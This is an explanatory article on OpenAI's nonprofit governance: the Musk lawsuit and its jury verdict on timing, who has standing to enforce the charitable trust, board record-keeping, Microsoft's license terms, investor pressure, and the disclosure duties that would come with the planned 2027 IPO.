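Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case by the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The California Supreme Court changed this in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*. Most of the college's trustees wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school, and a minority sued to stop them. Justice Roger Traynor let the case proceed. He accepted that charities need protection from "harassing litigation" by the general public, but reasoned that trustees are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs, and that an attorney general can't watch every charity in the state.

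Under *Holt*, a single director of the OpenAI Foundation could ask a California court to stop the other ten from misusing its assets. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano seem most likely to sue, since they serve only the Foundation, but a director who also sits on the company's board could sue too. The majority couldn't end the case by replacing the director who brought it, because the California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a charity's director may continue a suit after colleagues decline to reelect her. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, by contrast, left the board in November 2023 without suing, and probably lost their clearest right to sue by leaving.

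Delaware's supreme court refused in 2008 to let a company director sue on the company's behalf, so a Foundation director would want California law to apply. OpenAI argued that California's statute on who may sue doesn't cover a charity formed in Delaware. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, worked mainly there and allegedly breached its duties there. State judges don't have to follow her, but her reasoning could help a Foundation director who sues, and also California's attorney general if he ever sues the Foundation's directors.

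OpenAI Group's stockholders can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires those suing a private PBC to hold at least 2% of its shares between them. At OpenAI Group's valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is about $25 billion of stock. Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, as OpenAI plans for 2027, a holding worth $2 million is enough.

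Most investors who used this right would probably complain that the board had been too cautious. But an advocacy group that bought $2 million of stock could sue over decisions made after its purchase, arguing that the board had not been cautious enough. In either case, Delaware law would strongly protect PBC directors who had balanced these interests. A stockholder who accused directors of considering profit when deciding a safety issue might avoid the ownership threshold by arguing that section 367 covers only the duty to balance and that OpenAI Group's certificate forbids balancing on safety.

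### Musk's case as a donor

Donors have the least certain right to sue, because most gifts let the charity decide how to use the money. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million from 2016 to 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, and by November his complaint contained 26 claims. The first important ruling came in March 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. To get a preliminary injunction, which would stop the restructuring until a trial, Musk had to show that he was likely to win. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction because the existence of a trust was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. There was some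 evidence that Musk had also considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

The judge still warned OpenAI in her ruling that if the donations had created a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025). She offered a quick trial on that claim because of the public interest. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took her to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence (Stanford Law School, *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit*, 2025). OpenAI dropped the plan two months later. The attorneys general probably influenced that decision more than Musk did, but a fast trial would have added to the plan's risk.

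In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the main claims without a trial. Its lawyers argued that Musk lacked standing and that no charitable trust existed for him to enforce. Musk had made most of his donations through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at financial firms that legally own the money and pay it to charities the donor recommends. OpenAI argued that because he had taken a tax deduction and given up control of the money, any claim over it was no longer his.

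Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in January 2026. The funds had made the gifts on Musk's recommendation, and she thought OpenAI's rule would significantly weaken the enforcement of a great many charitable trusts. She also relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university failed to appoint someone with the required qualifications, and the court let the donor sue.

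Another judge could disagree with her ruling on donors. It depends on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law that judges often follow. The 1959 edition said that donors could not sue to enforce a charitable trust, and the 2012 edition says they can. California courts had generally moved from the older edition to the newer one, but OpenAI disputed that they had adopted this particular change.

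Musk also had much weaker evidence of his conditions than the UCLA donor, whose conditions were in a written agreement. A gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is for something more specific than the charity's general purposes, such as medical research. Musk relied on early emails and his own testimony about what the founders had agreed, and the judge found this evidence sufficient for a trial. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told jurors that no testimony or document showed any restriction on his donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

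### The trial and the question of timing

Musk dropped his fraud claims days before jury selection, leaving two of his original 26 claims for trial, Fortune (2026) reported. The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at another person's expense. Microsoft was also a defendant because Musk accused it of knowingly helping OpenAI breach the trust.

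Musk also changed his demands. In January he sought more than $100 billion from the nonprofit for himself, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). By the trial he wanted $150 billion to go to charity, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure. OpenAI called these "extravagant new remedies" that he had invented on the eve of trial. The original demand illustrates why the law restricts private suits. Musk accused OpenAI of enriching insiders at the charity's expense, but he was asking the charity to pay him several thousand times what he had donated.

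The trial began on April 28. Gonzalez Rogers split it into two phases, liability and then remedies. A nine-member jury heard the liability phase, but its verdict was advisory and had no force until she adopted it.

Jurors had to decide whether Musk had sued in time before they could consider whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. The charitable trust claim was therefore late if he had discovered the alleged breach, or should have discovered it, before August 5, 2021.

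Musk said he didn't understand what had happened until Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023. He described this deal as removing OpenAI's profit caps, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). His description overstates the change, because the January ruling describes an initial ceiling of $60 billion on Microsoft's return from that investment. With the ceilings of $20 billion and $12 billion on its earlier investments, this adds up to the $92 billion in Microsoft's planning documents.

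Musk had a better argument that OpenAI had withheld information from him. In March 2019, Altman told Musk about the capped-profit company and wrote that investors "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had explained the details of the cap, which let investors and employees take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received any of the remaining profit. She also found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer of all the nonprofit's employees and substantially all its intellectual property to the new company.

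But Musk knew a lot before August 2021. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That statement made it hard for him to claim, four years later, that he had had no reason to investigate.

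On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims were filed too late. Musk's damages expert was explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk interrupted with the news. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

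Lawsuits have time limits for good reasons. Memories fade, and by 2024 investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI on the assumption that its structure was lawful. But time limits also make it hard to enforce a charity's purpose when the charity changes gradually. In 2019, Musk would have had to persuade a judge that a small partnership, governed by the nonprofit's board and without a commercial product, already betrayed that purpose. By 2023 he had a much stronger case, but the jurors thought he had known enough to sue years earlier.

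### What the verdict left open

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder (2026) notes from the verdict form.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can a donor such as Musk sue to enforce a charitable trust? | Yes, according to the January 2026 ruling |
| Did Musk sue in time? | No |
| Did his donations create a charitable trust? | Open |
| If so, did Altman, Brockman or OpenAI breach it? | Open |
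| Did they enrich themselves unfairly? | Open |
| Did Microsoft knowingly help with a breach? | Open |
| Did the nonprofit get a fair price in the 2023 Microsoft deal or the 2025 recapitalization? | Open |

Both sides have claimed more than the jury found. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". The jurors rejected Musk's account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing, but they made no finding on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Musk wrote that "there is no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but no court has found that they did.

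Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and The Next Web (2026) reported in mid-June that his lawyers still planned to. He is unlikely to win by arguing that the jurors misread the evidence, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh said successful appeals over such time limits are "very rare" because the rule is usually clear. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal mistake, such as a wrong jury instruction about when the three years began.

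The unresolved claims in the lawsuit could also delay an appeal, since a losing party normally has to wait until the judge has dealt with every claim. Swift and Wilts (2026) report in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk won an order in July that could lead the judge to consider his remaining antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had its own claims against Musk, partly over his $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's interest. None of these claims requires a ruling on the charity's mission.

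The verdict in Musk's trial doesn't bind the states. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so he could in principle challenge the 2023 Microsoft deal until 2033. He would have to explain why he didn't object in 2025, and he might be able to do so by citing evidence from the trial.

### How a court reconstructs a decision

A judge reviewing a board's decision examines what the directors knew when they voted. The judge usually starts with the minutes, an official summary that a company lawyer or secretary normally writes after the meeting and the directors later approve. Minutes record who attended and what the board decided, but often include little of the discussion. If directors act without meeting, they sign a written consent, which may contain only the decision.

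Board papers, the slides and memos that directors receive before a meeting, are often more useful because they show what a director could have read. A judge will also look for reports from outside advisers, such as a bank's estimate of a company's value. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care.

Emails and text messages can contradict all of this, because people write them without expecting a judge to read them. Testimony comes last and fills the gaps, but witnesses forget, and many have reason to remember events in their own favor. A company can usually keep its lawyers' advice secret, so the document that best explains a decision may never reach the court.

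Two Delaware cases show what can happen to directors who have little evidence of how they reached a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the chief executive of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had arranged to sell it for $55 a share. The directors approved the sale at a two-hour meeting that most of them attended without knowing its purpose. They heard a 20-minute presentation and saw neither the merger agreement nor any study of the company's value. The price was far above the market price and the directors were experienced, but Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent because they could not show how they knew the price was good enough. The case settled for $23.5 million.

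The Disney directors won, but only after about nine years of litigation. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him after 14 months with a severance package worth about $130 million. Stockholders sued, and the courts at first found their complaint too weak but let them try again. The stockholders then used their right to inspect the company's records. The minutes showed so little discussion of Ovitz's contract that a judge let the case go to trial. The directors testified about what they had known, and the judge decided that they had fallen well short of good practice but had not been grossly negligent or acted in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2006. Disney might have avoided most of the litigation if its minutes had included what the court said a careful committee would have attached to them, a spreadsheet showing the cost of dismissing Ovitz at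 various times.

### Which records stockholders can demand

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right that the Disney stockholders had used to inspect company records. Under section 220 of the state's corporation law, stockholders with a proper purpose can inspect a company's books and records, and judges had sometimes included emails, especially where directors did business informally. The amendment defines books and records as a list of mostly formal documents, including board and committee minutes, the materials directors received for their decisions, and the questionnaires in which directors report their outside interests. A stockholder who wants anything else must show a compelling need for it and give clear and convincing evidence that it is essential.

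If a company has no minutes of a meeting, a judge can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which could include emails. Directors who keep proper minutes can therefore usually keep their private messages out of an early inspection. This rewards good record-keeping, but it also gives more weight to documents written by people who know that a stockholder may read them.

The amendments could keep OpenAI Group's stockholders from getting important evidence. Suppose a stockholder believes that the directors ignored a warning about a model. She could ask for the minutes and slides from the company's board meeting, but probably not for the messages in which engineers discussed the warning. She would also have trouble getting the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee, because it belongs to the Foundation's board and the Foundation isn't a subsidiary of OpenAI Group. If she had none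 of this evidence, a judge would probably dismiss her suit before discovery, when each side can demand the other's emails. The stockholders of MPower, the student lender, lost partly because they hadn't asked for internal records before suing.

The amendments don't limit what an attorney general can subpoena or what a plaintiff can obtain once a case is properly under way. Musk's lawsuit reached that stage, which is how Brockman's journal became public.

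### The journal, the memo and the messages

Greg Brockman kept personal notes in 2017 while OpenAI's founders argued about how to pay for computing power. That September, Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent word that he also wanted to keep it.

Brockman was less certain in private. In November he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a kind of for-profit company with a social purpose. He didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He thought "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". Other entries are about money, including one in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to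 $1B?"

Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a jury could take these notes as evidence that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. They are unusually strong evidence of what one founder was thinking, since he was writing only for himself. But people also use journals to try out ideas they later reject, and 16 months later OpenAI created a partnership under the nonprofit's control rather than carrying out the outright conversion that Brockman had called wrong. The jurors had to decide what Musk knew, and the journal couldn't show that because he hadn't seen it.

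Some of the other documents matter more for nonprofit control. In early 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered in an email whether its big donors knew about them. In February 2022, Altman emailed Microsoft plans for a new structure, partly to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". (Tax law forbids a charity to operate for the benefit of private individuals.) OpenAI was therefore considering ending the nonprofit's control more than two years before news outlets reported such a plan. It is unclear from Altman's email alone whether the directors knew, but the board's minutes from that period could show this.

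The record of Altman's dismissal in November 2023 has the opposite weakness, with plenty of private communication and little sign of a formal process. Ilya Sutskever sent the independent directors his 52-page memo in a disappearing email. A copy survived, and lawyers later questioned him about it. Without that copy, the directors would have had trouble proving what they had read before they voted. Disappearing messages are also risky once people expect a lawsuit. If a federal judge finds that someone destroyed messages to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to assume the contents were unfavorable to that person.

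If someone with standing had sued those directors, they would have been in a better position than Trans Union's board, because they had a long memo and had discussed the matter for weeks. But much of the memo was secondhand, and they had not fully investigated it. A few pages of minutes recording whom they had interviewed and why they believed the allegations would have helped them in court.

Altman's text messages with Mira Murati during that weekend are good evidence of what she told him. They are weaker evidence of the directors' reasons because she was relaying them, and a court would want to hear those reasons from the directors themselves.

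### Shivon Zilis on the early plans

Shivon Zilis advised OpenAI, worked for Musk and passed information between the founders. In her account of the 2017 talks, reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed many ways of raising money, some of them crazy, but never all agreed on one. The talks ended in 2018 in a "weird halfway breakup". Altman, Brockman and Sutskever accepted the existing nonprofit but remained interested in a for-profit company that could attract investors.

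Under cross-examination by Eddy, Zilis conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Documents showed that Musk had known about the subsidiary and considered investing in it. He declined, but said he was "supportive in spirit". As a director, Zilis had voted for the 2023 Microsoft deal, which Musk described as the moment when the others "stole the charity".

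These concessions hurt Musk's case, so her close ties to him make them more believable. The same ties are a reason for caution about her criticisms of Altman. After Musk left the board in 2018, she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing, and he said yes. She testified that she didn't discuss her work at OpenAI with him after she became a director in 2020.

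While Zilis was on the board, OpenAI considered a large agreement to buy energy from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Both disclosed their interests and stayed out of the vote, as directors with a conflict should. But Zilis testified that the proposal seemed "super out of left field", a big bet on a technology that Helion had not shown could work at scale, and that it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. Unless someone wrote down the directors' doubts and the answers they received, a judge reading the minutes would see only that the board had handled the conflict properly.

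### David Schizer's opinion

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain how nonprofit boards normally behave. He had spent three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. He had never been an expert witness before, and he estimated he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 for the work.

Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer, an expert witness, to assume a series of facts that Molo expected to prove. Schizer did not testify about whether those facts were true. Assuming they were, he concluded that OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice in several important ways. Some of these concerned Altman's alleged dishonesty about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review and the incomplete information he allegedly gave the board.

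Much of his testimony was about money. He said the nonprofit had given up significant value without adequately evaluating what it received in return, both in the 2023 deal, in which Microsoft put in $10 billion and increased its claim on OpenAI's future revenue, and in the 2025 recapitalization. He also questioned whether the terms were fair to the nonprofit.

Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson attacked Schizer's expertise, according to Piedmont Exedra. Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and couldn't value OpenAI's intellectual property. He answered that he didn't need to understand AI to say what a nonprofit board should do. That was a reasonable answer on procedure, since a board should get a valuation whatever it is selling. It was a weaker answer on whether the terms were fair, because someone who can't value what the nonprofit gave up can't say how much it lost.

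Jackson then pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was "any aspect of its mission" that OpenAI couldn't pursue for lack of money. Schizer replied that OpenAI could have had more if the board had done its job. A charity's directors have a duty to protect its assets however rich it is, and a large stake doesn't prove that they got a fair price for what they gave up, though Jackson's question probably worked well in front of a jury.

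Schizer's criticism is more convincing for 2023 than for 2025, when the nonprofit and Delaware's attorney general both had financial advisers. A board can also depart from customary practice without breaching a duty. But OpenAI could answer most of his criticism with documents. If the directors who approved the 2023 deal had an independent estimate of the profits they were giving up, and discussed it before they voted, the board papers and minutes should show it.

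## How growth changes the board's power

When the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they put at risk a company that investors valued at about $86 billion. OpenAI Group is now worth more than 14 times as much, and over a billion people use its products every week. The Foundation's legal rights haven't shrunk, since its Class N stock lets it elect the directors at any valuation. But using those rights can now cost far more people far more money, including many whom OpenAI relies on for funding, computing power or revenue.

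### Investors who also sell computing power

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Their commitments made up most of the $122 billion OpenAI had raised by the end of March.

Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing power. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. (Two large nuclear reactors produce about that much electricity.) If the Foundation slowed OpenAI's growth, an investor like Amazon could lose money on both its OpenAI stock and its sales to OpenAI.

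OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centers reportedly exceeded $665 billion by July. Its two funding rounds in 2026 have raised $133 billion, about a fifth of that, so most of the money has to come from customers or future investors. Long-term contracts for computing power often require the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If the Safety and Security Committee stopped a training run for three months, OpenAI could use some of the idle chips to run its existing products, but it might still have to pay for all of them.

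The Foundation has no veto over these contracts, so OpenAI Group's directors can commit the company to payments that make a later halt much more expensive. Nine of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board and could object there, but they would probably treat such a contract as ordinary business, where stockholders' profit counts.

Investors can't outvote the Foundation, but they can refuse to invest again. OpenAI's lawyers stressed this danger in a 2025 letter to California. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the article that first revealed the letter, concludes that the company fears anything that slows its fundraising.

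OpenAI's latest funding round is a rough test of how investors react to caution. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, and by early November the round had fallen short of its targets for both money raised and valuation. Reuters reported that investors had become less enthusiastic about AI companies generally, and that some had cut their estimate of Anthropic's value by a quarter. OpenAI missed its target valuation by only a sixth, so investors don't seem to have penalized it much for shelving one model.

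Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that OpenAI also wanted the new money in case its share offering is late. Cash reserves would help the Foundation too, because a company that can pay its bills for another year can better afford to delay a model.

### Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft's rights come from a contract with OpenAI, so the Foundation can't cancel them by replacing OpenAI Group's directors. The recapitalization gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI. The two companies changed several terms in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

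| Microsoft's right | Terms since April 2026 | Until |
|---|---|---|
| License to OpenAI's models and products | No longer exclusive | 2032 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Same percentage as before, but with a cap on the total | 2030 |
| First release of OpenAI's products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Applies unless Microsoft can't provide what a product needs and chooses not to | No date announced |

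The committee's power to halt a release comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and Microsoft isn't known to be a party to it. If the committee decided in 2028 that a model already on sale was dangerous, it could make OpenAI stop offering the model, but Microsoft would still have a license and might keep selling it. The Foundation would need Microsoft's cooperation, or a safety clause in the license that let OpenAI make Microsoft stop.

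Microsoft hasn't explained in its announcement whether the "models" covered by its license include those that OpenAI has built but not released. If they do, Microsoft might be able to demand a copy of a model that the committee had judged too dangerous to sell. The committee would be in a much better position if the license covered only released models, because it could act before Microsoft had any claim.

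Before the April changes, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which Quartz (2026) puts at 20%, depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare that it had, and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so directors can judge what a model can do without changing what the company owes.

Microsoft has less power over OpenAI than it had in 2023, when it paid for OpenAI's growth and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. The cap on OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft also makes Microsoft somewhat less sensitive to delays. If OpenAI would still reach the cap before 2030, a delay of a few months only postpones the payments.

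### Customers and governments that depend on the service

By February 2026, more than nine million paying business users relied on ChatGPT for work, and governments were building services on OpenAI's technology. Kitson reports that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, businesses now bring in most of the company's revenue. If a new model is delayed by a month, a person waiting for a better chatbot loses very little, but a company that has promised its own customers a product based on the model may lose sales, and it can buy from Anthropic next time.

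Withdrawing a model that people already use is much harder than postponing a new one, which leaves the old model running. If a hospital used an OpenAI model to decide which scans a doctor should read first, and the Foundation had the model switched off overnight because it could also help hackers, some patients would wait longer for a diagnosis. The Foundation's mission is to make AI benefit people, including those patients, so a director can't dismiss the harm from withdrawal as a commercial concern.

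As OpenAI grows and more people rely on its products, its managers gain a legitimate argument against withdrawing one, as well as a financial motive to exaggerate that argument. The Foundation could weaken the argument by requiring the company to keep an older, safer model ready as a replacement. Without one, directors might have to choose between leaving a known danger in place and causing a sudden failure of services that people depend on.

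Governments might not help the directors in that situation. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that a government may depend on the AI companies it regulates for its operations, investments and tax revenue. An official whose department uses OpenAI's models might urge the Foundation to keep them running, even if another part of the government was investigating their safety.

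### What a 5% loss would cost the Foundation

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself* gives OpenAI Group's valuation as $852 billion in mid-2026. If the committee delayed a model and investors then valued the company 5% lower, a holder of a quarter of the shares would lose about $10.7 billion.

OpenAI is now valued at $1.25 trillion, but the Foundation's current share is uncertain. OpenAI's last figure was 26%, as of the recapitalization. Investors have since bought $122 billion of new stock at a valuation of $852 billion, or about 14% of the company. If the Foundation received none of that stock, its share fell to about 22%. Aguilar and Bracy still put it at 26% in July, and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* still put Microsoft's share at 27% in April. Both were probably repeating the percentages from the recapitalization.

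| Valuation | Loss to all stockholders from a 5% fall | Foundation's loss at 26% | Foundation's loss at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $25 billion | $6.5 billion | It still held 26% |
| $852 billion (mid-2026) | $42.6 billion | $11.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $62.5 billion | $16.3 billion | $13.8 billion |

A delay with the same percentage effect now costs the Foundation at least twice as much as it did in October 2025. Even the lower figure is nearly 14 times the total grants the Foundation approved over about eight months of 2026.

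But the calculation leaves out the risk of releasing the model too early. If an early release had a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident that halved OpenAI's value, the average loss would also be 5%, and the delay would cost the Foundation nothing on balance. The valuation also leaves out most of the harm to other people, although the mission requires directors to put preventing that harm first.

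The loss would also be mainly on paper. November's valuation comes from the sale of less than 1% of the company, and the Foundation couldn't sell hundreds of billions of dollars of stock at that price. If the delayed model later sold well, the value might recover before the Foundation sold anything. A short delay would probably also have little effect on the Foundation's 15-year warrant.

A 5% fall also takes the same fraction of the Foundation's wealth at any valuation. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's 22% stake would fall from about $275 billion to $261 billion, and it wouldn't have to cancel any grants. A very rich charity should find it easier than a poor one to give up money for its purpose, so the Foundation's wealth is a weaker reason for caution about using its power than it appears from the figures. The other stockholders would lose more than $46 billion and may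 put more pressure on the Foundation's directors.

### The planned share offering

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A confidential filing lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, review a draft before investors see it. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list its shares in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman ruled out 2026 in September. In November Brockman said he believed the company would be ready in 2027. That year is still the only target for the listing.

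Public shareholders would presumably get a claim on future profits, regular financial reports and the freedom to sell whenever the market is open. If they held enough stock, they could also sue the directors over how the board balances profit and public benefit.

Outside investors would not be able to choose the board. The Foundation could refuse a rival's offer to buy the whole company, even at a high price. Investors also could not require directors to maximize profit, and on safety issues the company's certificate forbids directors from considering investors' profits.

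US stock exchanges call a company "controlled" when one holder has more than half the votes for directors. They exempt such companies from several rules, including the requirement for a majority of independent directors. OpenAI Group would probably qualify because of the Class N stock. But it couldn't use the full exemption, since the California memorandum requires an independent majority and independent committees. Public investors would therefore benefit from conditions that the state negotiated for a charity.

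### What OpenAI would have to disclose

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a registration statement describing its business, main risks, largest holders and dealings with its own directors. It also has to attach its certificate of incorporation and most important contracts, although it may black out some sensitive terms. If OpenAI went public, it would have to explain the Class N rights and the mission-only rule in that statement. It might also have to publish the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The SEC judges whether the disclosure is adequate, not whether the shares are a good investment or the structure serves the mission.

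Two groups have asked the SEC to look closely at OpenAI's public offering. On May 12, 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine other state attorneys general wrote to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, out of concern for their residents' retirement savings. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares because many of them hold funds that automatically buy large listed companies. The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", in a passage quoted in WHK Radio's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. His outside stakes justify demanding full disclosure whether or not that accusation is fair.

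The EyesOnOpenAI coalition sent the SEC a separate letter, mainly about the charity's control. In it, Aguilar and Bracy argue that the SEC should pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI describes how its governance could hurt investors financially. They point out that the certificate doesn't define the safety and security decisions that the Foundation has authority over. They also object to the SEC's proposal to require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations. They say OpenAI would be the first company controlled by a US charity of this type to go public, so investors would have few precedents to study.

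The coalition wants the Foundation to act like a real charity, and it is warning investors that this might cost them money. The warning could backfire if investors demanded that the Foundation's control be weakened. But the Foundation would have to agree to that, so investors who dislike the arrangement are more likely to offer a lower price.

### Securities lawsuits

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors can be personally liable unless they show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the company wrote. People who buy shares later normally have to prove intent or recklessness.

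These suits could make directors more careful about safety. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested models. If OpenAI had been a listed company in July 2026 and its shares had fallen when the Hugging Face attack became public, stockholders could have made a similar allegation and asked for damages.

Halting a profitable model is different, because losing money isn't fraud. If OpenAI had clearly warned buyers that the Foundation might stop a launch for the sake of the mission, buyers would struggle to argue that they were misled when it did. The Foundation's directors therefore have a selfish reason to support the full disclosure that the coalition wants. A bland description of the charity's control would help sell the shares, but it would leave the directors more exposed to such claims when they used their powers.

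A stock market listing could still discourage the committee from delaying models. Zico Kolter testified that it had often done so by asking for more data, and hardly anyone outside the company knew. After a listing, OpenAI might have to disclose a long delay to an important model, and its share price could fall within minutes. A committee member who only wanted another week of tests might hesitate to ask. Companies and their insurers usually pay the settlements in securities cases, but directors have to testify and have their emails read in court.

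If the Foundation's directors knew of a serious safety problem that the public didn't, selling its OpenAI stock could amount to insider trading. The Foundation might have to wait until OpenAI had disclosed the problem, even if it needed the money for medical research.

### Does the search for profit wear the structure down?

A public company can lose its social aims even if most of its shareholders support them, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift." A bidder offers to buy the company at a higher price and run it purely for profit. Each small shareholder sells because one person's shares won't decide the outcome, and the company abandons aims that its owners would together have preferred to keep. The Foundation can prevent this at OpenAI by refusing the takeover.

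The legal scholars Fried and Reiter therefore worry about a different danger, that investors have too little power over the Foundation's directors. They are right about votes, but pressure for profit can also reach the directors through contracts, fundraising and the people they work with, and Class N stock does not protect against those. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who opposed OpenAI's original restructuring, wrote at the time that the nonprofit was already "under the control of For-Profit OpenAI", even though the nonprofit had the legal right to run the business.

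Directors can also come to treat growth as the mission without breaking a rule or acting dishonestly. Not for Private Gain (2025), from law and governance experts and former employees, reminded the attorneys general that OpenAI's mission is not "building AGI". A director who has just approved a large data center contract may find it hard to keep this in mind, because OpenAI can pay for the data center only if it keeps building and selling more capable models.

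Rosenbacke and colleagues, who come mostly from medicine, public health and management, think the problem affects the whole industry. They argue that investors reward speed and each company can slow only itself, so nobody is in a position to refuse. The last claim is too strong for OpenAI, where a committee has written authority to stop a release. They also suggest a useful test, counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Kolter's two formal delays would count, but OpenAI has not published a total.

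### How size could strengthen the board

The investors who put $133 billion into OpenAI in 2026 accepted the Foundation's control in writing, since the company's certificate gave the Foundation, a charity, the power to choose the board. They can't plausibly claim to be surprised if it uses that power. The size of their investment also weakens the argument that nonprofit control makes it impossible to raise money, though it may show only that they don't expect the Foundation to do anything drastic.

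OpenAI's staff would also find it harder to move to another company together than in 2023, when almost all of them defeated the board by threatening to join Microsoft. Microsoft could offer to hire them all over a weekend then, but the staff had grown nearly sixfold by March 2026. Employees who left now would also leave behind a much more valuable business, including its customer contracts, data center capacity and hundreds of millions of user accounts. A rival could still hire the few hundred researchers who matter most, so the board would still have to take a threat to leave seriously.

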